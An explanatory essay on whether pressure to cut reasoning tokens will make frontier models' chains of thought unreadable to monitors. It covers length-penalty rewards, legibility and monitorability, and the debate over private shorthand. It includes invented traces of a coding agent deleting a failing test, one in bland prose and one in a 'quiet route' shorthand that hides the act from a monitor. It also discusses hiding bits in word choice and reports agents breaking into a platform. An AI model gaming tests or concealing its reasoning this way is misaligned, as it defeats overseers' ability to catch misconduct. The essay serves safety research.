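# Will pressure to use fewer tokens make the reasoning of frontier AI models unreadable?

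## Why reasoning tokens cost money and what counts as unreadable

A reasoning model is a language model that writes working notes before it answers. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought, or the reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the method widely known in late 2024 and early 2025, and most of the strongest models now use it. Because the notes are mostly in ordinary language, a person or a second model can read them and look for deception, cheating or mistakes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since said that its monitor of reasoning traces would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

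The notes are also expensive, and developers have good reasons to want them shorter. Some researchers expect this pressure to turn the notes into a shorthand that nobody outside the model can follow. Others expect them to stay readable. The disagreement depends on how models produce the notes, what training rewards, and what a reader needs from them.

### How training shapes the trace

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) formally describes how a model generates a response. Given a prompt and all the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. The chain of thought is the tokens the model writes this way before its final answer. Each token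 requires another pass through the network, and later passes can use the tokens already written, so a longer chain of thought gives the model more computation and something like scratch paper.

Before 2024, users mostly obtained such traces by asking a chat model to think step by step. Developers now train models to produce them, largely with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, and a checker compares each final answer with the known solution. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the tokens in the better-scoring attempts. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) states that, under its own version of this reward, only the final answer has to match and the intermediate steps can be anything. The writing in the trace isn't graded, but training still changes it because some traces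 lead to correct answers more often than others. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this process as effectively a search for the chains of thought that most help the model reach a high-reward answer.

This reward also doesn't depend on length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer that took 50 tokens earns the same as one that took 2,000, which leads to a lot of padding. In *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe an elementary-school problem on which the reasoning model QwQ-32B used 1,248 tokens and a comparable model without long reasoning used 30. Another of their examples is a problem about how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. QwQ-32B restated the problem at length and reached the answer, 3. It then looked for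 another interpretation, another unit, a trick in the wording and a possible misreading, and arrived at 3 again. Developers could cut much of a trace like this without removing anything useful to a reader.

### What a trace costs

Customers who use OpenAI's models through its API never see the raw reasoning tokens, but they pay for them at the output rate. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says a single response may contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out.

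In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $20 per million output tokens, so a reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens costs the customer $0.40. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, the trace takes 200 seconds to write. Cutting it by 30% leaves 14,000 tokens, which cost $0.28 and take 140 seconds. That saves 12 cents and one minute per request, or $120,000 over a million such requests. Actual speeds can be lower. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at which the full trace would take more than six minutes and the 30% cut would save nearly two. The waits add up when an agent works through dozens of steps in sequence.

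These figures are prices, not the developer's costs. OpenAI sells the same Sol tokens at $10 per million to customers who can wait for batch processing and at $40 to those who pay for its fast mode, so the trace above sells for $0.20, $0.40 or $0.80. The $20 rate is promotional and guaranteed only through November 21, 2026. What the tokens cost OpenAI in chips, memory and electricity is not public, and it probably does not rise in proportion to length. Arora and Zanette note that in the standard transformer architecture, the computation for attention (the step in which each new token draws on all earlier ones) grows with the square of the length, while the memory that holds the earlier tokens grows in proportion to it. Ignoring the prompt, a 30% cut in length therefore removes about half of the attention computation, since 0.7 squared is 0.49.

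Companies that sell tokens have a reason to sell fewer of them, because customers compare the cost of a finished task. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found in 2025 that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which sometimes made them more expensive per query despite their lower price per token. Customers' attention to total cost matters to developers, so they advertise token savings. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic was promoting Claude Opus 4.5 on savings of up to 76% on key benchmarks, and The Decoder described the later Opus 5 as a response to price pressure from GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese competitors. Arora and Zanette observe that high running costs can make a company operate at a loss when it must match a rival's offer.

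Developers also benefit from shorter traces when no customer pays by the token. A user on a flat monthly subscription pays the same whether a trace is 2,000 tokens or 20,000, so the developer pays for the extra tokens. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to write enormous numbers of traces, and Qu and colleagues report that very long ones make training unstable and use a lot of memory. Developers would therefore still want shorter traces even if token prices fell sharply.

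### A penalty on length

Developers can shorten traces in several ways. They can offer customers a setting for reasoning effort, instruct the model to be brief, or stop it at a fixed limit. The method that matters most for the dispute is a length penalty, a term in the training reward that gives less credit to longer responses, because it changes the model's habits and not just a single reply. In Arora and Zanette's version the reward for one attempt is

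R = c × [1 − α × σ(z)], where z = (L − μ) / s

c is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and L is the number of tokens in the response. μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to the same prompt, so z measures how long this response is compared with other correct ones. σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets the strength of the penalty by choosing α, which is at least 0 and below 1. At α = 0, the formula reduces to the plain outcome reward.

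The design protects accuracy in two ways. Response lengths are compared only within the same prompt, so a hard problem on which every correct response is long carries no extra penalty. A correct response also always outscores a wrong one, no matter how long the correct response is, because α × σ(z) never reaches 1.

Suppose the model answers one question correctly four times, in 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 7,000 tokens. The mean is 4,000 and the standard deviation about 1,871. For simplicity, this example leaves out the function σ and sets α to 0.1, so the reward is 1 − 0.1z. The last column subtracts from each reward the average of the other three. Arora and Zanette use this difference to decide how strongly to raise or lower the probability of each attempt.

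| Tokens | z | Reward (1 − 0.1z) | Reward minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −1.07 | 1.107 | +0.143 |
| 3,000 | −0.53 | 1.053 | +0.071 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 7,000 | 1.60 | 0.840 | −0.214 |

Restoring σ keeps the order but narrows the gaps, and rewards range from 0.974 for the shortest response to 0.917 for the longest. Under the plain outcome reward, all four attempts would earn 1, every entry in the last column would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the question. With the penalty, training makes the 7,000-token attempt less likely even though its answer is right. When a model already solves a problem every time, only the length of its responses changes the reward.

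Other researchers have tried many variants. The penalty in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) rises in proportion to length. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) cuts off any response that reaches a fixed limit. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys many other designs, some of which limit the bonus for brevity early in training so that responses do not shrink to almost nothing. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) still includes Arora and Zanette's formula among the length-control methods it compares. The technical report on Kimi k1.5, a Chinese model, describes a similar length penalty, but the developers of the leading closed models have not published the exact rewards they use.

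All these formulas calculate the reward from correctness and token count, without measuring whether a person can read the trace. A 2,000-token trace in tidy English and one of the same length in private symbols both earn 1.107 if they end in the right answer, so the formula neither penalizes nor rewards obscurity. It also counts tokens rather than letters, so abbreviating a word doesn't necessarily save anything. A common English word is often a single token already, and an unusual abbreviation of it may take two. Whether a length penalty damages readability therefore depends on which savings the model finds first, and on which of them it can make without losing accuracy.

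### Four ways a trace can change

People who argue about "shorter" or "unreadable" reasoning often mean different changes. The table shows four of them, each with an invented trace for the robe problem.

| Outcome | Invented trace | Can a person follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same prose, less repetition | The robe takes 2 bolts of blue. White is half of that, so 1 bolt. The total is 3. | Yes |
| Human-like shorthand | blue 2, white half → 1, tot 3 | Yes, with slight effort |
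| Drifted or garbled text | lantern two, lantern folds under, so harbor the three | No |
| Reasoning no longer written | The answer is 3. | Yes, but it contains no reasoning |

Cutting repetition makes reasoning almost no harder to read, and usually makes it easier. Shorthand takes somewhat more effort to follow. Nous Research compared the traces of two open models on a competition problem about apples on six trees. DeepSeek-R1-0528 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 268. The shorter traces had clipped sentences, little formatting and far fewer repeated checks, so they combine the first two rows of the table. Anyone who remembers school algebra can follow the gpt-oss-120b trace that Nous Research printed. Some developers of prompting methods ask for this style explicitly. Qu and colleagues describe one such method, Chain-of-Draft, which instructs a model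 to write only minimal notes for each step.

Drifted text, unlike shorthand, need not save any tokens. The invented garbled trace above is longer than the shorthand and contains less information, so a strange trace is not, on its own, evidence that cost pressure made it strange. Davies and Bearman cite observations of frontier models departing from standard English and using words in ways that are unnatural to a human reader. They also mention a recent OpenAI report on misaligned agents that printed plain-language "translations" next to excerpts from the traces, presumably because the originals were too hard to read. This kind of garbling is obvious on inspection, but semantic drift, in which a model gradually attaches new meanings to ordinary words, could be harder to notice because the sentences may still look normal.

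In the last row, the model carries out the steps inside the network and writes only the result. OpenAI's 2025 study names this as a risk of length limits, which encourage models to reason less. The remaining text can be in perfect English, so Davies and Bearman treat this as a separate failure from unreadable language. In their account, monitoring requires that a trace exist and that the model need it for complex reasoning, and readability matters only if both conditions are met.

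Nobody can tell these cases apart from the token count alone. A fall from 3,104 tokens to 268 could come from any of them or a mixture, so somebody has to read the traces.

### Legible, monitorable, faithful

A trace that reads well may still be of little use to someone overseeing the model, and researchers use three terms to distinguish the possibilities.

Legibility is how well a human or another model can understand the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), scores it from 0, for gibberish, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. A trace gets a 2 if only some parts make sense. The score doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a confused trace that explores wrong paths can still get a 4. The paper also scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a person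 would need to reach the same answer. In the robe example, garbling the reasoning lowers legibility, while leaving it out lowers coverage.

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior, such as whether it is cheating on a task. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a more capable monitor may extract more from the same reasoning trace.

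In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) define a step in a trace as faithful when its content reflects the internal computation that produces the output. They require evidence that the model's activations encode that content and that the encoding helps cause the answer. Emmons and colleagues think nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret what goes on inside the network. That is partly why they measure legibility and coverage.

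The following invented trace shows how far legibility and monitorability can come apart. A coding agent has the job of fixing a program that fails one of its tests, and it writes:

> I need to get all the tests to pass. Let me look at the files and consider the options. One approach is clearly simpler than the others, so I will go with that. This should work. Applying the change now.

The agent then deletes the failing test. Every sentence of the trace is plain English, so it would earn a 4 for legibility, and all of its statements may be true. But the trace gives a monitor no information about the deletion, because it omits the one decision that mattered, which approach to take. Checking what the agent did to the files would work better.

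A monitor can also have the whole trace and still miss what is wrong. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade three open-weight reasoning models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Its grades for the smallest model's analyses were exactly right 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across all three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the text could be understood. The test is small, with 54 to 59 cases per model, and judging a technical argument is probably harder than spotting an open statement of intent to cheat.

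### The forecasting question

To be scorable, a forecast about "unreadable reasoning" must specify which text and tasks it covers and what counts as unreadable. It should cover the raw trace, because the summaries that companies show to customers come from a separate step and can read smoothly even when the trace does not. It should cover only tasks that a model cannot do without writing a trace, since on easy ones the text may have little to do with the answer. The legibility scale of Emmons and colleagues supplies a convenient threshold. In their 2025 test of five models, each model's average legibility was above 97% of the maximum and no trace scored below 2, so an average of 2 or lower would be a drastic change. The forecast should not adopt the scale's low score for any trace in a language other than the user's, because fluent Chinese is not unreadable in the sense at issue.

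The question is also about cause. Traces could become garbled for reasons unrelated to cost, and a correct prediction of illegible text would then have the wrong explanation. Comparing models trained with and without pressure on length would help identify the cause, as would checking whether the garbled passages are shorter than plain versions of the same reasoning. Models might also stop writing their reasoning down while the remaining text stays clear. That would make oversight harder, but it would count as a "no" here.

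Given those choices, the question has two parts. The first is whether, by a given date, the raw traces of at least one leading developer's flagship model will average 2 or lower on the 0-to-4 legibility scale. The second is whether pressure to save tokens will be a main cause. The average covers only tasks that the model cannot do without the traces, and any foreign language is translated before scoring.

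## The case that cost pressure will produce unreadable shorthand

Some researchers expect a length penalty to do more than trim repetition. Their argument rests on four claims:

- Developers widely use length penalties when they train reasoning models.
- The training reward does not depend on whether anyone can read the trace.
- Ordinary prose is not the densest way for a model to carry information to its own next step.
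- Small changes in how a model writes accumulate over long training.

If all of these claims hold, a model that has cut all its padding can still earn more reward by fitting more information into each token, and training does not correct it when the text becomes hard for a person to follow. The use of length penalties and the lack of a readability term are documented, at least for models whose developers publish their methods. The claims about density and accumulation are mostly inferred from how models work.

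### Pressure that continues after the padding is gone

DeepSeek has disclosed using a length penalty for its V3.2 model, as the makers of Kimi k1.5 did for theirs. Outsiders can only infer whether the leading closed models are trained the same way. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives length penalties as its first example of why monitorability might decline. This suggests that people at OpenAI take the pressure seriously, though the paper lists possible risks and does not describe OpenAI's own training.

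Under Arora and Zanette's formula, the pressure to shorten continues even after a model has cut its repetition, because the formula measures each correct response's length relative to the mean and spread of all the correct ones. Take four correct responses of 100, 105, 110 and 125 tokens. Their mean is 110 and their standard deviation about 9.4, so they have the same z values, and earn the same rewards, as the responses of 2,000 to 7,000 tokens in the earlier example. Cutting ten tokens from a terse response therefore earns as much as cutting 2,000 from a long one in that example. A fixed cutoff like NVIDIA's, by contrast, gives no extra reward for shortening a response that already fits.

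The need for accuracy limits compression. In the example, a habit that shortened the longest responses to the length of the shortest would raise the reward for a correct answer from 0.917 to 0.974, so it would increase the average reward only if it made fewer than about 6% of the correct answers wrong. Training therefore rewards compression as long as the model can still use what it wrote.

In practice, training can shape the trace in ways the formula leaves out. DeepSeek also rewards V3.2 for keeping its trace in one language. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that some recent OpenAI models were accidentally trained with their traces visible to the language models that scored their attempts. Anthropic has made a similar mistake. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and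 colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, adds that training answers to look good to people may indirectly change the trace, because the same weights often produce both. The claim that rewards ignore readability is therefore accurate for the published length penalties but only roughly accurate for whole training pipelines.

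### How much information a token can carry

Korbak and colleagues explain why a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. A transformer computes each token by passing information up through a stack of layers. Later tokens can draw on the internal results of earlier ones, but information can return from a high layer to a low one only through the token that the model writes, which enters again at the bottom. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which the model uses as working memory. They add, "By default, humans can understand this chain of thought." The architecture doesn't explain this readability, which Korbak and colleagues attribute to habits that the model picked up from human text in pretraining. People who expect compression accept that the model has to write, but predict that it will lose those habits.

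A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) can carry at most 17 bits of information. Prose uses much less than that because grammar and convention make many words easy to guess, such as the "of" in "2 bolts of blue". A model under a length penalty can drop these words first, which produces ordinary shorthand. To shorten its reasoning further, it has to pack more meaning into the remaining tokens.

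In the comments on 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), an essay on why reasoning traces turn odd, a reader called MattN argued that ordinary-looking text has plenty of room for hidden information. A model that writes "I need to make a firm plan" could have written "robust", "sound", "reliable", "reasonable", "accurate", "clear" or "smart" instead of "firm". A choice among eight words can carry 3 bits of information, and punctuation, white space, word counts and patterns of repetition can carry more. Twenty such word choices would provide 60 bits, enough to pick out one of about a billion billion possibilities, in text that looks like bland filler.

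These are upper limits, however. A model usually draws each word at random from the probabilities it has computed, and the random part of the choice carries nothing about the computation. The information that a word does carry is

I = H(word) − H(word | state)

H(word) is the uncertainty about the word for someone who does not know the model's internal state, and H(word | state) is the uncertainty for someone who does. If the model always gives the eight words equal probability, both terms are 3 bits and the word carries no information about the state. Suppose instead that each state gives one word a 90% probability and splits the rest equally among the other seven, and that each word is the favored one equally often. H(word) is still 3 bits, but H(word | state) falls to about 0.75 bits, so the word carries about 2.25 bits. To use such a channel, a model would have to learn to tie its word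 choices this closely to its internal state and to read them back later. MattN shows that word choices could carry this much information but gives no evidence that any model uses them this way.

1a3orn replied that the choice between these words already carries meaning. A plan can be reasonable without being robust, and a competent writer picks the word that fits. It is unclear why a model would build a second code, unrelated to those meanings, when it can already use them. 1a3orn also cited research in which reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has, and other work in which models struggled to reason in hidden codes even when researchers tried to teach them to.

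This is a good reply to the idea of a secret code beneath normal prose, but it is weaker against shorthand, in which a word keeps its ordinary meaning and also acquires a more specific one. A length penalty also doesn't directly reward a hidden code, which saves tokens only if the model leaves out the text it replaces. A careful reader might then notice the gaps.

There is a little evidence that requiring a model to write plainly makes it perform worse. Another commenter on 1a3orn's essay quotes DeepSeek's report on R1, whose performance fell slightly when its developers added a language-consistency reward. 1a3orn thinks a loss like this counts against the idea that odd language is only random drift, because correcting random drift should not hurt performance. But DeepSeek was discouraging the mixing of languages, so the result is weak evidence on whether compressed English works better than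 full sentences.

### Notes that only their writer can read

People who write for others have to keep their abbreviations understandable. During training, a reasoning model mostly writes for itself, since the same network produces the trace and uses it. The researcher Bronson Schoen has studied raw traces from o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. Schoen compares the traces from after o3's main training but before its safety training to personal notes typed on a phone. To Schoen, they look less like an alien language than like a private shorthand that has evolved over time and that other people probably could not read. Schoen considers such shorthand the most likely way for traces to become useless as evidence of misalignment without the model trying to hide anything.

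Schoen treats length penalties as a secondary cause of unreadable reasoning. Schoen predicts that "by default", meaning without countermeasures, "you get semantic drift at minimum", plus "compression given everyone uses various forms of length penalties". Schoen thinks drift is the harder problem for a reader, but that countermeasures requiring few resources probably exist. If Schoen is right, removing every length penalty would make traces longer and perhaps easier to follow, but words would still change their meanings.

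Someone who writes "same trick as Tuesday" in their notes remembers Tuesday, but a model normally starts a new problem without access to its earlier traces. A private symbol must therefore get its meaning from the current trace or from training. If the model defines the symbol in the trace, for example by writing "call this route W", a monitor with the whole trace can look it up. If the symbol got its meaning in training, the definition exists only in the model's weights. Only this second kind of symbol would remain unreadable to a patient reader, and it could arise only if small changes built up over many training updates.

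### From odd words to a private vocabulary

1a3orn gives six possible explanations for strange traces, one of which is such a buildup. o3 used "watchers" to mean people who might be reading its reasoning, a slightly unusual sense that anyone can still work out. Over a long training run, more words might take on special senses, and the connections between them might become stranger, until they amounted to a new language. 1a3orn thinks researchers have focused too much on this explanation and too little on others, such as useless habits that training happened to reinforce.

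A small advantage for shorter wording can compound quickly during training. Suppose a model uses a shortened form of some phrase 1% of the time, and each training update multiplies the odds of the shortened form by 1.01. After 500 updates the odds are about 145 times higher and the model uses the shortened form 59% of the time, rising to more than 99% after 1,000 updates. These numbers are invented, and it is a strong assumption that every update favors the shortened form. If that form sometimes led to wrong answers, some updates would favor the full phrase instead.

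Some training methods also limit drift by penalizing a model for moving too far from the probabilities of a reference model, the one that training started from. The commenter emanuelr gave this as a reason to doubt that models will drift into a new language, but noted that developers may train in several rounds and replace the reference model between them. The penalty would then limit each round separately, so the total change could be larger.

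The closest thing to a direct observation of accumulation is a remark Schoen quoted in the same discussion from Meta's report on CWM, an open-weight coding model. Gibberish typically earned lower rewards and became rarer early in reinforcement learning, but it could become more common later, when some attempts that contained it succeeded and training reinforced them, especially on agentic software-engineering tasks. Training can therefore amplify unreadable text without anyone intending it, though nothing in the remark links the gibberish to a length penalty. In the OpenAI study, by contrast, Guan and colleagues found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning in the runs they studied.

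### What the published warnings predict

Korbak and colleagues give several reasons why monitorability might not last, two of which are relevant here. First, developers are spending more of their computing power on outcome-based training, which uses less data that humans wrote or judged, so models may lose the incentive to stay legible. They cite earlier experiments in which language models rewarded for outcomes drifted away from legible English. Second, a length penalty might lead a model to skip important reasoning steps, and direct pressure to be brief could make the trace a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions.

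The paper therefore connects unreadable text with large-scale reinforcement learning, and length penalties with missing or misleading steps. The prediction that length penalties will make the text unreadable combines these two worries. Korbak and colleagues call it "imaginable" that a model could use tokens with meanings nobody can decode, but they do not predict this for current models.

Other warnings are similarly broad, in that they are compatible with compression but don't depend on it. Emmons and colleagues write that changes to training rewards, or architectures that let a model reason without text, could end human-readable reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that technical and commercial pressures could end visibility into a model's reasoning. It gives the example of a developer who turns down a slight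 gain in capability because it would make the traces much less legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's coauthors, said in September 2026 that monitoring could become harder for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI has since acknowledged that its flagship model GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Korbak, who now works there, has called the trend deeply worrying. According to The Stack, OpenAI says Astra's traces are shorter and often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. But this is closer to the warning about skipped steps than to the one about unreadable shorthand.

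### The olympiad proofs

In July 2025 many people outside the AI laboratories saw an unusually terse style for the first time, in proofs written by an experimental OpenAI model. *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* in Scientific American recounts how a three-person team set out to train a model that could think on its own for hours, and how the model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI published its proofs for five of the six problems, and Alexander Wei, who led the work, apologized in advance for their "distinct style".

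*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* collects differing reactions to the two companies' results. Colin Fraser found one of OpenAI's proofs impenetrable and Google's proof of the same problem hard but readable. Ernest Davis compared OpenAI's proofs to an informal talk by an unpracticed speaker who keeps muttering reassurances that he is on the right track. He thought proofs from Google's model and earlier language models could go into a textbook with little editing. The olympiad's president said that graders found most of Google's solutions easy to follow.

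In an online discussion of the style, one commenter wondered whether the cost of tokens explained the concise, often ungrammatical sentences. Another agreed that developers have strong economic reasons to favor short sequences that produce correct answers. This commenter was glad that the reasoning was still legible but expected the pressure to encourage jargon, which could quickly make a chain of thought unreadable to people. No other statement of the position ties unreadability so directly to cost.

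Others in the discussion objected that OpenAI had published final proofs, which the model submits as answers, and that pressure to shorten reasoning would not apply to those. Defenders of the cost explanation answered that habits from the reasoning might carry over into the answer, or that the model might save tokens on drafts and never clean them up. Other explanations did not involve cost. The automatic grader in training might have favored this form of proof, or OpenAI might not have trained a research prototype to write well. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the model was more efficient with its thinking, but his remark does not settle which explanation is right.

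The proofs are also a poor example of unreadability. Three former olympiad medalists graded each one for OpenAI and agreed unanimously on the scores, so experts could follow the arguments closely enough to check them. The episode does show that a capable model can write text that one reader finds impenetrable but another can grade.

### A new language, or English too dense to follow

The more modest prediction is that traces will remain recognizably English but become too dense, or too private in their use of words, for an outsider to follow reliably. People who make this case are often taken to predict something stronger, that models will invent a new language. That would require a vocabulary whose meanings a reader cannot recover from ordinary usage, and training would have to build it up without losing accuracy on the way. Schoen has rejected this reading and says that nobody in the dispute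 is arguing for a language that appears from nothing.

The modest version would already harm oversight. Consider again the coding agent that deletes a failing test, this time with an invented trace in shorthand:

> t3 still red. mismatch, same kind as before. quiet route ok here. do it, then tidy.

Every word in the example except "t3" is ordinary English, and most people would guess that a test is failing. But if the model learned in training to write "quiet route" both for removing a check and for making a small repair without comment, a reader can't tell from the phrase which one it will do. Suppose the phrase appears in 2,000 of 100,000 traces, and the agent deletes a test in 10 of those 2,000. A monitor that flags the phrase sends 1,990 harmless cases to a human reviewer, and one that ignores it misses all 10 deletions. Korbak and colleagues note that misbehaving models often state their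 intentions outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack", which are much easier to catch.

Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French while its monitor knows no French. The monitor learns nothing, even though all the information is there. A monitor that knew French would solve that problem, and a more capable monitor might also be able to read dense shorthand. Emmons and colleagues suggest studying whether AI monitors can understand traces that humans cannot. A participant in the olympiad discussion proposed asking a fresh copy of the same model to interpret its reasoning, but called this much shakier than text that any model can read. The human overseer would have to rely on the AI's translation and could do little to check it against the original.

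This kind of harm could also occur even if the forecasting question resolves "no". A rater might give the shorthand trace above a 2 or a 3 on the legibility scale of Emmons and colleagues, since most of its parts make sense. A model whose traces averaged 2.8 would score well above the level at which text counts as unreadable, but a monitor could still miss the sentences that mattered.

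## The case that models will keep writing in human language

Before reinforcement learning begins, a model learns from an enormous amount of human text, much of it unedited, such as forum posts, chat logs and rough working. It therefore learns how people write when they are in a hurry, and when it later comes under pressure to be brief, copying that style is easier than inventing a new one.

Two pseudonymous writers, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist, have developed the argument in most detail. The latter writes about language models and has rerun one of the disputed experiments. Both claim less than their critics sometimes suggest. 1a3orn doubts that models will slide into a new language, at least before some kind of superintelligence arrives, but expects reasoning traces to become denser as models improve. 1a3orn also would not be surprised if some ordinary words took on more formal meanings, as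 "watchers" did in o3's traces, but considers this only jargon, far short of a new language.

nostalgebraist does not claim that models end up writing polished English by default, and thinks there is little evidence about what makes a trace more or less legible. nostalgebraist's own view is that the pressure to perform well does not strongly determine legibility at current levels of capability. It could go either way, depending on the details of training and on how the model writes when reinforcement learning starts.

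### What training can find

The argument starts from 1a3orn's point that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens habits a model already has. This is plausible because training can only reward text that the model produces. If a model drops "the" in one sentence out of twenty, a few hundred attempts will contain many clipped sentences for a length penalty to favor. But if the model would choose each token of a ten-token sentence in a private code with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would write the whole sentence about once in 10^30 attempts, so in practice training would never reward it.

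The penalty on departures from a reference model, where developers use one, works in the same direction. Developers usually measure the departure as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities and multiply it by a coefficient, β. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the probability of a trace y would be

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

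Here π_ref(y) is the probability of the trace under the reference model and R(y) is its reward. Suppose the reference model writes a familiar shorthand with probability 1 in 100 and a coded version with probability 1 in 10^30. Suppose also that the code earns 0.05 more reward because it is shorter. At β = 0.01, the extra reward multiplies the relative odds of the code by exp(5), or about 148, which is far too little to close a gap of 28 orders of magnitude. At β = 0.0005, the multiplier is exp(100), or about 10^43, which would make the code more likely than the shorthand if training could find it.

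The penalty therefore protects human language only if developers set it high enough. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes experiments with penalty coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1, where a negative value rewards departure from the base model. According to the paper, lower values let training optimize the reward more strongly but risk linguistic drift.

A model that stays close to its starting point may still write things that mean nothing. In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, the commenter emanuelr gives the example of a simulated lunar lander that keeps firing its rockets at random after landing, because its original policy fired them at random. Similarly, a reasoning trace could still look like human writing while parts of it no longer helped the model reach its answer.

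The best objection to this step is that a private code can develop gradually. One word can change its meaning, and the next training update then starts from the changed model. A participant in another discussion with 1a3orn pointed out that training constantly adjusts a model's representation of every token, as a side effect of whatever else the model is learning. So a model, unlike a person, doesn't have to make a separate and strenuous effort to invent a language.

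1a3orn replied that people's thoughts also constantly adjust what words mean to them, and cited an analogy by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine compared speakers of the same language to bushes clipped into the same elephant shape, with different branches underneath. The analogy illustrates how private differences in meaning can coexist with a shared language. But the clipping represents other speakers' reactions to what a person says. Outcome-based training has no equivalent, so the analogy also supports the objection.

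1a3orn has better evidence from the traces. In DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning about logic puzzles, sentences lost their verbs as the trace went on, spaces disappeared after commas, and an occasional Chinese word appeared in the English. 1a3orn thinks this looks more like the notes of a bilingual person working quickly than the beginning of a new language. Many of the model's abbreviations don't save tokens, which would be odd if training had shaped them for that purpose.

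1a3orn read hundreds of traces from open-weight models and got the impression that their shorthand was always an imitation of human shorthand. The most telling example is a spelling mistake in one model's trace, which contained the meaningless 也不知到 where 也不知道 ("also don't know") would fit. The last characters of the two phrases sound the same, and people who type Chinese by its pronunciation easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from people who do. This is good evidence about where the current style came from, but weaker evidence about what much longer training would do to it.

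### Inventing a language to solve a problem

1a3orn also suggests that inventing a language is rarely the most efficient way for a person to solve a problem. Lojban, a language constructed to be less ambiguous than natural ones, has played no part in important scientific discoveries. When people do invent something to help them think, it is usually a notation, such as the symbols of calculus, which 1a3orn describes as a small appendix to an existing language.

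Some readers thought this put the boundary between jargon and a new language in the wrong place. People have invented mathematical, logical and programming languages and used them successfully on problems that have nothing to do with language. One reader argued that the boundary is blurry, since both jargon and new languages can arise from optimization or from drift, and both may work only when combined with a larger language.

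The comparison with one person working on one problem also understates what a model could gain. Someone who invents a notation for a single problem does all the work of inventing it and uses it once. Training covers a huge number of problems, so even a symbol that saves two tokens could be worth learning if the model uses it often enough. Similarly, calculus notation has lasted because generations of people have reused it.

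These examples make a private notation more plausible, but not necessarily an unreadable one. Mathematicians define their symbols in ordinary language, and designers of programming languages write manuals, because they want other people to use what they have invented. Outcome-based training gives a model no such incentive to define its symbols.

A more general objection is that human language stays stable because people need others to understand them, and a reasoning trace has no such audience during training. 1a3orn answers partly from personal experience, reporting thinking almost entirely in terms that make sense to others and finding that private terms are usually a sign of unclear or mistaken thoughts. If that is true in general, shared language helps with thinking as well as communicating, so a model would have a reason to keep it even without a reader. But 1a3orn has spent a lifetime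 talking to other people, so this experience can't show what would happen to someone who stopped. Human languages also change over time, even though people need to be understood.

### How dense English can get

Even if a model does need to fit more into each token, 1a3orn argues, it could become much more concise before it reached the limits of English. 1a3orn names George Orwell, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the essayist Gwern as writers whose good essays carry far more information per word than a typical reasoning trace and remain readable.

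In Nous Research's comparison, a trace less than a tenth as long as another was still easy to follow. The two came from different models, so the comparison does not show that either could shorten its own reasoning that much without losing accuracy.

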